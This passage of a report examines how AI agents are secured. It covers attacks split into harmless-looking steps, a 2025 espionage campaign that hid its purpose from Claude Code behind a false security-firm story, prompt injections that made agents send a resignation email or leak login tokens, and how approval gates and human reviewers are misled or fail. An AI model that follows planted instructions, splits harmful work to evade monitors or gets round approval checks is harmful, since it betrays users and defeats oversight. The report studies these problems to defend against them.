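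The paper describes the steps as passing six families of classifiers, but only two determined whether a step passed. WildGuard, one of the other four, flagged 16 of the 42 steps in the attack plans and seven of the 24 in harmless plans, so it wasn't much use for telling the two kinds of plan apart. PromptGuard, which looks for prompt injection, flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans and all eight harmless ones.

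Ahad and colleagues measure how well a plan avoids detection with a fragmentation score,

FS(P) = 1 − the highest risk score that any deciding classifier gives any step of plan P.

If a classifier blocks steps that score at least τ, a plan gets through when FS(P) is greater than 1 − τ. This follows directly from the definition, though the paper presents it as a theorem, and it doesn't prove that every check on single steps must fail. When the researchers asked a general language model to look for violations in individual steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans, so better checks on each step might have caught some of these attacks. The detailed results also list one of the ten violations as visible in a single step, which leaves nine that clearly depended on the combination of steps.

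Their proposed defence examines the whole plan before any step runs. A language model reads the plan and has to cite the policy clause the plan breaks. The paper reports that this check, combined with rules that follow data through the plan, caught all ten attacks. That result is circular, because a plan counted as an attack only if the same model had already judged it unsafe. The defence also flagged none of the eight harmless plans, which is more informative, but eight is a small sample. A check that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight.

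The data-flow rules offer better evidence, since they played no part in deciding what counted as an attack. They flagged nine of the ten violating plans and none of the harmless ones. The rule that fired most often flagged plans that collected data in bulk in one step and sent it to an outside destination in another. It works like a running total, but the system keeps a list of what the agent has read instead of a sum. Once customer records are on the list, the agent needs approval to send anything outside.

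These rules missed one plan because they depend on keywords. Ahad and colleagues tested prompted models, not a live business system, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents would produce such plans. A weaker planning model produced violations in 36% of the 14 scenarios, a rate that was lower partly because it failed to make a usable plan in five of them. The researchers conclude that better planners make the problem worse, which is plausible, but they compared only two models.

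### An espionage campaign split into small tasks

Attackers can defeat a check on the whole plan by hiding the plan from the operator and sending each task separately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign in which a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

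The attackers divided the work into small tasks and withheld their overall purpose from the model. They also claimed to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing defences. According to Anthropic's full report, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Because the attackers used both methods, the case can't show how much splitting the work contributed.

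The campaign suggests that a provider should keep a history across requests. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. Anthropic did not publish the threshold that triggered detection or say how many requests came before it. It banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, so the activity was spread over more than one account, and each account's total would have included only part of it.

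Anthropic said it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and was developing earlier detection and better ways to investigate attacks spread over many requests. A provider could also group requests by the outside organisation they concern and count them together, which would link accounts working on the same target. This would also flag legitimate security testers, who examine one organisation's systems intensively. The provider could ask them for proof that the organisation had authorised the test, then confirm it with the organisation using contact details the provider had found independently.

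## Judging tool calls by what they do

Running totals and data-flow rules work only if the system can determine what each action does, and a tool call often doesn't show that. When a coding agent proposes to run a script, the command may contain little more than the script's name. An approval gate, the human or automated component that allows or blocks proposed tool calls, can't distinguish a script that tidies a file from one that deletes a database if it checks only the command.

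### How a dangerous tool call comes to look routine

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to delete the leftovers of the last build and compile the program again. The agent proposes the usual command, which runs instructions stored in a project file. Those instructions delete only the leftovers in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another. Because the command is identical in both, a gate that checks only the command can't distinguish them.

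In this example, the developer's request is honest and the agent chose a normal command. The harmful instructions could come from a careless colleague as easily as from an attacker who tampered with the project.

In other cases, planted text misleads the agent itself. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that attackers hide instructions in ordinary-looking data, such as emails and web pages. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes such an attack on OpenAI's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions it found hidden in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation email instead. Sending email is routine for an email agent, so a gate could have caught this email only by comparing its recipient and content with the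 user's request.

### Login tokens in a public comment thread

A demonstration by the security company Trend Micro shows how a system can have many controls and still lack one on the tool call itself. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes an AI agent that sorts support tickets and can query the company's database. During normal work, the agent reads a ticket containing planted instructions. It then fetches authentication tokens (codes that give access to an account) and posts them in a public comment thread.

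In this scenario, the company's firewall scans for hostile code, but the ticket is plain text. The database runs in an isolated container that the agent is supposed to have access to. Permissions limit which tables the agent can open, but not which rows it can take. The activity log shows an approved account using approved tools.

An agent sorting a ticket has no reason to publish login tokens, so the system should have checked the comment just before the agent posted it. A data-flow rule like those Ahad and colleagues tested could have held the comment for approval. Denying the agent access to the token table would have been simpler.

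The case is a demonstration by a security vendor, not a theft reported by a victim. Park does identify a real weak component, a supposedly read-only database connector with a publicly known flaw. Users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times before it disappeared from the public software library Docker Hub, shortly after Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026. The download count doesn't show how many of those copies users connected to an agent.

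### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the permission prompts in Claude Code with an automated review. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own "always allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
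3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including web requests and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

A broad rule in the first tier, such as one that allows every Python command, would let dangerous commands skip the classifier, so auto mode suspends broad rules and keeps narrow ones. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. An operator can remove most of this risk by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each check adds a delay.

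In the third tier, a fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the reasoning stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

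When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In an interactive session, auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code also blocks an action when the review produces no verdict, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode strips out the agent's messages, because the agent might argue that the user had already approved an action and persuade the classifier. It also strips out tool output, which can contain planted text. Suppose an agent reads a file containing instructions to send the project's passwords to a website, and it tries to comply. The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords to an outside address, something the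 user didn't request.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real overeager actions when the agent's messages and tool output were included. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The separation has since become less strict. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent follows. A team should therefore review changes to that file as carefully as changes to its permission rules.

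The agent still reads tool output, so a separate probe scans that output first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, planted text has to get past the probe, redirect the agent and lead to a tool call that the classifier accepts without having read the text.

Delegation can also make a task the user never authorised appear authorised, because the instructions an agent gives a helper agent look to the helper like a user's request. Auto mode checks the task at the handover, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's own messages, and reviews the helper's actions again when the helper reports back.

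### How OpenAI's Auto-review decides

Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. The main agent works inside the sandbox, which limits where it can write and whether it can use the network.
2. When it needs to go further, for example to edit a file elsewhere or contact a blocked site, it requests approval.
3. A separate reviewer agent receives the exact request with a compact transcript and decides whether the action should run.
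4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If not, the main agent receives the reason and must find a materially safer route or ask the user.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. After the seven denials, the main agent found another way four times and asked the user three times. People therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right.

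Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that people and automated attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees.

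### What each reviewer may read

Both gates put the decision in a separate model call, but they give that model different evidence.

| Evidence | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool output | No | Relevant output |
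| Extra checks | Claude Code reports uncommitted work before commands that would discard it | Reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

The auto mode column describes reviews that Claude Code itself requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

Tool output lets a reviewer check where the agent got its information. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster, and the agent tries to cancel a job by its number. The reviewer in Auto-review may have the list the agent took the number from. The classifier in auto mode can't tell whether the number came from a list or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep text planted by an attacker away from the classifier. In Auto-review, planted text in the list could reach the reviewer.

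Neither design can always determine what an unfamiliar script will do. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge an action's real effect. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the classifier can read it in that tool call. If the script was already in the project, its contents would appear only in tool output, which auto mode removes from the classifier's input. Auto-review's reviewer could open the script, but it reviews only commands that need to leave the sandbox, so a script can still delete the developer's work inside the sandbox without review.

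### Hard denials and checks on where data goes

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A hard denial doesn't depend on consent, because no user request or exception can lift it. Anthropic also uses soft denials, which cover destructive actions that a user may authorise by naming them precisely. For example, asking an agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's file history on a shared server.

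The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets outside the organisation. According to Anthropic, a user who still wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. That extra step also protects against a disguised request in which someone persuades the user to approve the transfer in the chat.

Hard denials are still written in plain language for a model to interpret, so the classifier may misjudge whether one applies. For limits that must always hold, Anthropic recommends deny rules, which ordinary software applies before the classifier runs. Rules that match a command's text can miss an action, because the same action can often be written another way. Withholding the credential the action needs avoids both problems.

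An operator can also remove the built-in protection by accident. If a settings file lists its own hard denials without including the defaults, the rule against exfiltration no longer applies. The operator should therefore check the rules in force after every change, and Claude Code can print them on request.

Whether an upload is routine can depend entirely on its destination, because code that belongs in a team's private repository may be a leak in a public one. By default, auto mode trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories connected to it when the session started. It treats any repository the agent connects later as external, so the agent can't make a destination trusted by adding it. Anthropic also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before code goes there.

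OpenAI (2026) applies a similar rule to network access in its own use of Codex. It allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A support desk could similarly let its chatbot email the address on file without approval but require approval for any other address.

In Park's demonstration, the tokens went to a comment thread in the company's own support system. Checking the destination against a list of trusted company systems would not have stopped them. A destination check has to cover who can read the data there as well as who runs the system.

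### Running the command before approving it

Caper, a gate that Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, bases its decision on what a command has actually done. For each shell command, it takes five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's copy of the project.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off, recording what happens to files, processes and attempted connections. It holds back the output from the agent.
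3. It condenses the record into a short effects report.
4. A language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the results of the trial run. A command therefore can't do something harmless in the trial and then something else in a second, real run.

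The raw record of a command is typically about 62.5 kilobytes, most of it irrelevant, while the typical report is 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, reads of password files, and output. For small text files, it includes the content before and after the change. It also links each output or attempted transfer to the files the same process had already read, so the approver can see if a process read a password file before trying to contact an outside server.

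The report can contain text that an attacker wrote, so Caper tells the approver to treat everything in it as evidence and never as instructions. Caper also tells the approver not to treat a lack of recorded network or password-related effects as proof of safety.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration, which changes how a database stores its data, but the requested command also deleted three tables. The effects report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, leaving the tables intact. Claude Code's auto mode had let the original command run.

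The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approver typically takes another 3.2 seconds. On one benchmark, model costs were about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent without approval. The added cost is small for a coding session, but the delay would be noticeable in an agent that runs hundreds of short commands.

### Safe twins

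A gate that blocked every command would prevent all harm but be useless, so a test has to measure false alarms as well as misses. To measure false alarms, Wu and colleagues pair each dangerous task with a safe twin. In the dangerous task, the agent is asked to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. The safe twin has the same request, command and project files, but its tool does only the requested job. Blocking the tool in the twin is therefore always a false alarm.

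The researchers built 102 such pairs from 13 small projects in an earlier benchmark and named the set YoloFS-Ext. The tools range from readable scripts to compiled programs whose source code is missing. They ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous version caused the damage and the safe one didn't.

The dangerous task and its harmless twin differ only in the tool's code, so a gate that examines neither the code nor its effects cannot distinguish them. TS-Guard, an existing gate that scores the risk of each proposed call, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 8.8% of twins. It blocked 39% of all the commands it reviewed, so it wasn't lenient, yet 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

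A support desk can use twins too. A tester could request password resets for two test accounts, using the same wording and the same email address, with that address on file for only one of them. Instagram's faulty tool would have sent a reset link in both cases.

### What observed effects change

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems and with variants of its own approver. An agent may avoid or undo harm without the gate's help, so the middle column doesn't exactly measure a gate's miss rate.

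| Approval system | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Six existing systems | 35.3% to 94.1% | 0% to 15.7%, for the five that can block |
| Caper's approver with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the effects report, the approver allowed less harm than any existing system but stopped nearly two thirds of the harmless tools. Letting a model read the scripts and predict their effects reduced the harm further without reducing false alarms. A model can't read a compiled program, and with predictions alone the approver blocked every compiled twin. With observed effects, the number of twins blocked fell from 63 to one. Harm occurred in eight tasks, compared with four when using predictions, but a gap that small could easily be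 chance.

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands of this kind, of which ten are harmful. A false alarm rate of 61.8% would block about 6,200 harmless commands, and a rate of 1.0% about 100. Even at 1.0%, most blocked commands would be harmless. The agent can often recover by trying another approach, so most of those false alarms need not interrupt a person.

The 1.0% covers only the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so at least five of the 102 twins had a command blocked. Whether those other blocks were justified is less clear.

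Caper also did well on SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of harms, such as leaked credentials and weakened security settings. On the benchmark's 682 shell tasks, the rate of harmful outcomes was 6.7% with Caper, 14.8% to 21.2% with the existing systems, and 19.7% without approval. These figures use scoring that Wu and colleagues had corrected for errors, but Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%. It wasn't best on every type of harm. For example, Auto mode did slightly better on destroyed data.

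On SABER, Caper reduced the share of tasks the agent safely completed to 48.6%, from 57.4% without approval. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no matching safe versions of its tasks, so nobody can tell how many of those blocks were necessary.

Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, and both gates used an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of the Anthropic model that auto mode normally uses. The test is therefore good evidence that observed effects help a reviewer, but it only weakly indicates how often auto mode fails in normal use.

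Observing what a tool call does isn't enough if the observation comes too late or goes to the wrong judge. YoloFS, the existing system with the least harm on the twin benchmark, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

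The approver also has to be capable. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model, judging tool calls by their observed effects cut its false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Giving the approver more context didn't help either. When it saw only the command and the effects report, one dangerous task ended in harm and it blocked no twins. When it saw the full conversation, eight dangerous tasks ended in harm. The conversation may give the approver reasons to excuse damage, which would fit Anthropic's result with the agent's messages. In real use, the approver still needs to see the user's request, because the user may want the files deleted.

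### What Caper can't undo or observe

Caper can restore files in its container, but it can't undo a payment, an email or a change on someone else's server, so Wu and colleagues keep the network off during the trial. They suggest that a real deployment could send traffic to a recording proxy, which logs each request and returns a placeholder. The approver would then see what the command tried to send. A command that needs a real response from the outside service couldn't finish this way.

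A support desk could apply the idea to its own records. The account service could prepare a change of email address inside a database transaction, which the database can cancel before it becomes final, and show an approver the old and new values. The service would have to hold all outgoing messages until the change is approved, because canceling the transaction can't recall a reset link that has already been sent. The approver would still need proof that the owner wanted the change, because a takeover and a legitimate change can have the same effects.

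Caper judges each command from a single run, but a tool that was harmless in that run may do something else on another date or in another environment. Caper would examine the tool again if the agent reran it, but not if someone later ran it outside Caper. Caper reviews only shell commands and leaves other tools, such as direct file edits, to the agent's existing permission rules.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might delay the harm, mislead the approver through the report or split the damage across several commands. The running totals and data-flow rules described in the previous section would help against splitting.

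Attacks can succeed much more often once attackers adapt them to their target. In tests published in January 2025, CAISI raised the success rate of planted instructions against an agent from 11% to 81% by developing attacks for that agent's model. The model was older and had no gate like Caper, so these figures don't predict how well Caper would work, but they do make 7.8% a poor estimate of harm under a determined attack.

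### Independent tests that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review under prompt injection, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic couldn't tune its products to the scenarios because Trajectory Labs withheld them.

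Anthropic reports these results:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The difference in attack success rates, 0% with auto mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, is mostly due to the models. Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without the gate, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI results are better evidence of a gate's effect, because attacks succeeded about 69% less often with Auto-review than with full access.

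Anthropic commissioned and published the comparison, and it had an interest in the result. The set-up also limits what the figures show about either product. Trajectory Labs built its own connection to the browser, so the test left out safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. It optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any model in the table. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the figures.

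None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 4% on the true success rate for attacks like those tested. This uses the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of independent trials. Each scenario counts as one trial because the ten attempts at it aren't independent. Counting all 720 attempts separately would give a misleadingly low limit of about 0.4%.

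Auto-review's rate of 5.83% is similarly hard to translate into risk, because an attacker may be able to try again. The 42 successes in 720 attempts could come from as few as five scenarios where the attack worked almost every time, or from as many as 42 where it worked once. An attacker with ten tries could therefore succeed in anywhere from 7% to 58% of scenarios. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each in its earlier tests, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

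## Making human approval more than a habit

Auto mode and Auto-review escalate to the user when the agent can't find a safe way to continue, and support desks send their riskiest requests to an employee. Escalation helps only if that person examines the request. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code, it published a controlled study of how often people do this.

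### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

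The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

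Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers had little reason to protect an environment that held none of their own work. Someone who approves a destructive command in a throwaway project might refuse it on a company database. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch on their own projects, though the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

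Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same at the start and the end. But testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random in sessions of similar length, part of the decline may reflect which testers were still being tested when it appeared.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Neither comparison shows that a careful reviewer does worse than the classifier. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called the feature "arguably a regression"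 for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What approval rates can't show

Users accept 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them approve by reflex. But most prompts are for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

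If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. An operator couldn't distinguish the two by their approval rates.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence that they pay attention to plans. The rejection rate doesn't show that users find hidden dangers. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or does more than necessary, whereas a permission prompt for a single command gives them much less to disagree with.

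### Independent evidence on repeated prompts

In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026), a software developer, reports results from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Misses became more common towards the end of a run, though players were also running out of time.

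Players of the game caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The players knew to look for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas each tester saw one planted command in a whole session. Dangers are usually rare at work too, so the testers' situation is more realistic in that respect.

Habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated, also affects browser warnings. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections, and a 2020 review that found attention declined after two or three exposures. As with permission prompts, clicking through may be reasonable if most warnings are false alarms.

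Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code didn't reliably carry over to actions. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, at 70% compared with 43% of the others. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the researchers were not selling an approval product.

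### Phishing training in a hospital system

An operator might respond by training reviewers to pay attention. The best evidence on such training concerns phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system sent ten different simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked received one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an error page.

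Phishing training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. In UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, one message fooled 1.8% of its recipients and another fooled 30.8%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a course may already be more careful.

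Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found training ineffective in a study of about 4,000 people at a US-based financial technology company. By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that simulated emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. That figure describes a trend over time, and many employees were on leave during the summer and ignored their email. The choice of email changed the results so much at UC San Diego Health that a fall over time is weak evidence unless an untrained group received the same messages.

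An operator shouldn't count on training to fix a badly designed approval step, even though reviewing a tool call differs from reading email and a company can require reviewers to finish a course.

### Letting users write the rules in advance

If people stop reading prompts, they could instead decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

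One group had to allow or deny every action. A second decided only the cases a model referred to them. The third wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides every action | Model refers some | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
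| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excess actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. No task required access to private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

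Some of the excess actions may have been welcome. Every user in the rules group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 61% in the rules group and 32% in the group that decided every action. The difference in blocking between these two groups remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference from the model-assisted group didn't. The study can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt protected by the rules, but their prompts also covered only the actions they had set to "ask".

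Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A standing rule protects people only if it refuses something, so a support desk's operator should set the refusals itself and let users choose among safe options. Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send back to them before they choose it.

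### Fewer and larger decisions

Combining many small approvals into one decision gives the reviewer fewer prompts and more reason to read each one. A support employee could approve a whole proposed resolution ("replace the lost parcel and refund the postage") instead of each lookup and message. Anthropic's figures on plans and the fall in its testers' performance after 50 prompts both support this.

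But problems are easier to miss in a larger decision. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people working on programming tasks with an agent, found that participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that produced no visible error. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, or misread evidence of it.

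A plan also describes what the agent intends to do, and the agent may later do something else. The desk can group reversible steps into one approval but should still require separate approval for each account-control action or large payment. Grouping those with routine steps would make it easier for an attacker to hide one.

### Showing the effect of an action

Reviewers often see a command or the requester's explanation instead of what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 reported problems partly to prompts that didn't show what a command would do to the user's files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent.

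The clearest experimental result comes from Caper, which blocked far fewer harmless tools once its approver could see a command's actual effects. But the approver Wu and colleagues tested was a language model, which reads the whole report every time. The best evidence about people is a correlation. Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of risky action without close review, though they may just be more careful in general.

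For an account-control action, the support desk's screen could put these facts first:

- the old and new contact details, side by side
- whether the new address already appears on other accounts
- what the change will let its holder do, such as reset the password
- which proof of ownership the account service checked, and the result

The customer's story and the chatbot's summary can go below, since the sender can influence both.

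A clear display doesn't guarantee a good decision. Yan's participants all saw plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many they hadn't asked for. Wauters suspects that players overlooked information the game displayed just above the prompt. A display can also narrow a reviewer's view. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the page around it.

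### A second approver

Two people can catch problems that one would miss. If software blocks an irreversible action until both approve, it also stops a single employee from skipping the check, as Clorox alleges happened at its help desk. Half of the developers in the survey said they required extra human review for high-risk changes.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how good the reviewers are and whether they make the same mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of attacks, together they catch 96%. If each catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, together they catch only about 25%. Reviewers who see the same screen are likely to miss the same attacks, and each may rely on the other.

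Anthropic's results suggest that even a person and a model tend to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode allowed 116 of these commands. The testers would have blocked about 16 of those if their decisions had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they blocked six. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

At the example desk, about 1,902 account-control actions a month pass the strong check, two of them takeovers. Having a second person review each action, at $4 a review, would cost about $7,600 and save at most $10,000, so the reviewer would have to catch more than three quarters of those takeovers to justify the cost. Most reviewers probably wouldn't. A second approver makes more sense for rare actions with much larger potential losses, such as resetting an administrator's login. The second approver should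 also gather separate evidence, for example by phoning the owner on a number already on file, and should decide before learning the first approver's answer.

### Planted test requests

A planted test is a fake dangerous request that the operator shows reviewers to see whether they stop it. Unlike an approval rate, it measures attention directly. Anthropic's study shows how to run these tests safely by changing only what the reviewer sees, so that approval has no effect. A support desk could use test accounts with no real owner and have the account service discard any approved change.

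The desk needs a fair number of tests to estimate a reviewer's miss rate. By the rule of three, a reviewer who stops all 20 planted requests could still have a miss rate of up to about 15%. With 100 tests and no misses, the limit falls to about 3%. At five minutes each, 100 tests take just over eight hours of staff time, so a small desk may have to pool results from several reviewers. The desk should also plant harmless requests that look similar, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything will get a perfect score.

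The results depend heavily on how hard the tests are. The same staff would seem much more vigilant if tested with the phishing email that fooled 1.8% of recipients than with the one that fooled 30.8%. To track performance over time, the desk should keep the mix of difficulty constant and rotate the examples so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

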